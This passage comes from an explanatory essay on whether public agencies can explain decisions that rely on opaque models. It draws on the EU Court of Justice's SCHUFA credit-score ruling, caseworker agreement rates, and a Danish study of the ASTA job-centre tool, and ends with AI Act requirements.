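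The court ruled that the company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might be able to comply by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

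The court agrees with Olsen and colleagues that a formula or list of weights rarely helps anyone contest a decision. But the ruling also requires an accurate account of how the system used the person's data, which the human standard does not. If a lender refused someone because of their address, a plausible explanation based on income would not meet this requirement.

The Dutch student finance agency could have used its sheet to give such an account in a short, accurate letter. It could have told some vocational students that they would not have counted as high risk if they had been at university in the same circumstances. This would have given them an obvious ground for complaint.

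Opaque models can sometimes meet this requirement, because a counterfactual explanation can be accurate even if nobody can follow the model's calculation. Such an explanation is harder to understand when dozens of facts would have to change to alter the result, as was sometimes the case with Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model.

### When a person makes the final decision

Jason, a team leader at the Danish Business Authority, thought that when the agency forcibly dissolved a company, the law required it to show a court only the human decision. He may be right about companies. EU data protection law protects people, so a company could not rely directly on the ruling about credit scores. If a caseworker dissolved a company because it had filed no accounts, a court could check that fact without knowing why a model had selected the file. The caseworker's reasons would still have to be true and complete.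 If the model's score had been decisive, a letter that left it out could mislead the court.

The claim is less reliable for decisions about individuals. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

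EU law generally forbids automated decisions with serious effects unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract requires them, or legislation permits them with safeguards. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case before it, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the customer would usually have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender usually could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which calculated it, would not have had to.

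SCHUFA sent its scores to other organisations, so the ruling does not settle what happens when an agency scores its own clients. But the ruling makes it risky for an agency to rely on a caseworker's signature, because a court would probably ask how much the caseworker influenced the decision. The Austrian dispute over the job-seeker model also depends partly on how much counsellors influence decisions.

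Agencies could collect evidence on this by recording how often caseworkers uphold the model's flags. If a benefits agency's model is right in 75 of every 100 flags, like the invented fraud model at 0.6, caseworkers who made no mistakes would uphold 75. If they uphold 98, at least 23 of those are wrong, and the agency would struggle to show that its staff were deciding for themselves. A figure near 75 would not prove that they were, since caseworkers could reject 25 flags and choose the wrong ones. The court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement could also mean that the model is very good.

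Some official decisions involve no caseworker. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied four areas of Danish administration and found that in three of them, including farm subsidies and illness benefits, systems made 70–80% of decisions without a public servant. The agency then has no separate human reasons to show a court, but it remains responsible for the decisions and cannot pass that responsibility to the company that built the software.

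### The Danish job-centre tool ASTA

Caseworkers also need reasons they can use in their own thinking. Several Danish job centres tested ASTA, a machine-learning model that used 50 facts about newly unemployed people to estimate their risk of long-term unemployment. It gave each person a colour, from green for low risk to red for high. Caseworkers could accept the result or change it by adding a note to the file.

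*Beslutningsunderstøttende algoritmer i det offentlige* (Næsborg-Andersen, Ullits and Hammerslev, 2023) examined what this meant for the duty to give reasons. It relied on an earlier field study by other researchers, two of whom had helped propose the human standard. The field study consisted of about ten hours of observation and 16 interviews with four caseworkers in one municipality.

The caseworkers mostly knew which facts ASTA could use, but not how much each had counted in a particular case, so they found it hard to act on a sound objection. For example, they noticed that ASTA took account of whether people had updated their online CVs when the job centre had not yet told them to. A caseworker who knew that this had moved someone from green to yellow could have moved them back, but without that information could only distrust every result a little. One caseworker said there was no time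 to go through 50 variables.

The caseworkers also had no figures for how often ASTA was wrong, so they judged it by what they were used to. One complained that only about 20 to 25 of every 300 people came out green or red, and wanted more. Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the caseworker's habits more than a fault in the model. Perhaps most newly unemployed people do have a middling risk. The caseworker could not tell from the colours or from experience whether this was so, and some caseworkers stopped using the results.

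The law did not require anyone to justify the colours, because they only guided the next step in a case and did not decide anyone's rights. Næsborg-Andersen and colleagues therefore consider what would have happened if a job centre had used them in a formal decision. Danish law requires an unfavourable decision to state the rules, the important facts and the main considerations behind it. It would not be enough for a caseworker to write that ASTA's score had formed part of an overall assessment. The researchers conclude that the caseworkers could not have met the requirement, because they could not explain the score to themselves.

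As Olsen and colleagues might reply, a caseworker could leave out the score and justify the decision from the person's work history, provided the history alone would have led to the same decision. Otherwise, the score was part of the real reason, and the caseworker has to either hide it or cite it without being able to defend it.

The four caseworkers used ASTA while it was still a trial, so they may have been more dismissive of it than staff who depended on such a tool every day. The analysis is also less specific to opaque models than it seems, because its argument that people can hold only about four variables in mind at once would apply equally to a readable regression with 50 inputs. Adding a list of reasons to ASTA might not have helped the caseworkers much, since such lists did little to help the Portuguese job counsellors.

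### Whether understanding the limits is enough

The ASTA project ended because the municipalities lacked a sufficient legal basis for profiling people in this way, and better training for caseworkers could not have provided one.

None of these rules treats knowledge of a model's limits as sufficient. Suppose a benefits agency trained its caseworkers so well that they could predict most of an opaque model's mistakes. It would have a strong case under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, once they apply. Before using the model on claimants, it would still need:

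- legal authority to process their data for that purpose
- a system whose provider had met the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality and accuracy
- an assessment of how its use could affect people's fundamental rights
- a way to tell claimants that the system plays a part in decisions about them
- true legal grounds for each decision, and an account of the model's role for anyone entitled to one.

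The same rules do not forbid opaque models or require an agency to look for a readable one first, though Rudin would like such a requirement. They affect the choice of model indirectly. An agency that cannot find out how a system used a claimant's data will have trouble explaining the system's role, even if its staff know the error rates well. If the supplier won't provide that information, the agency may have to choose a different model or keep the score out of decisions that require an explanation.
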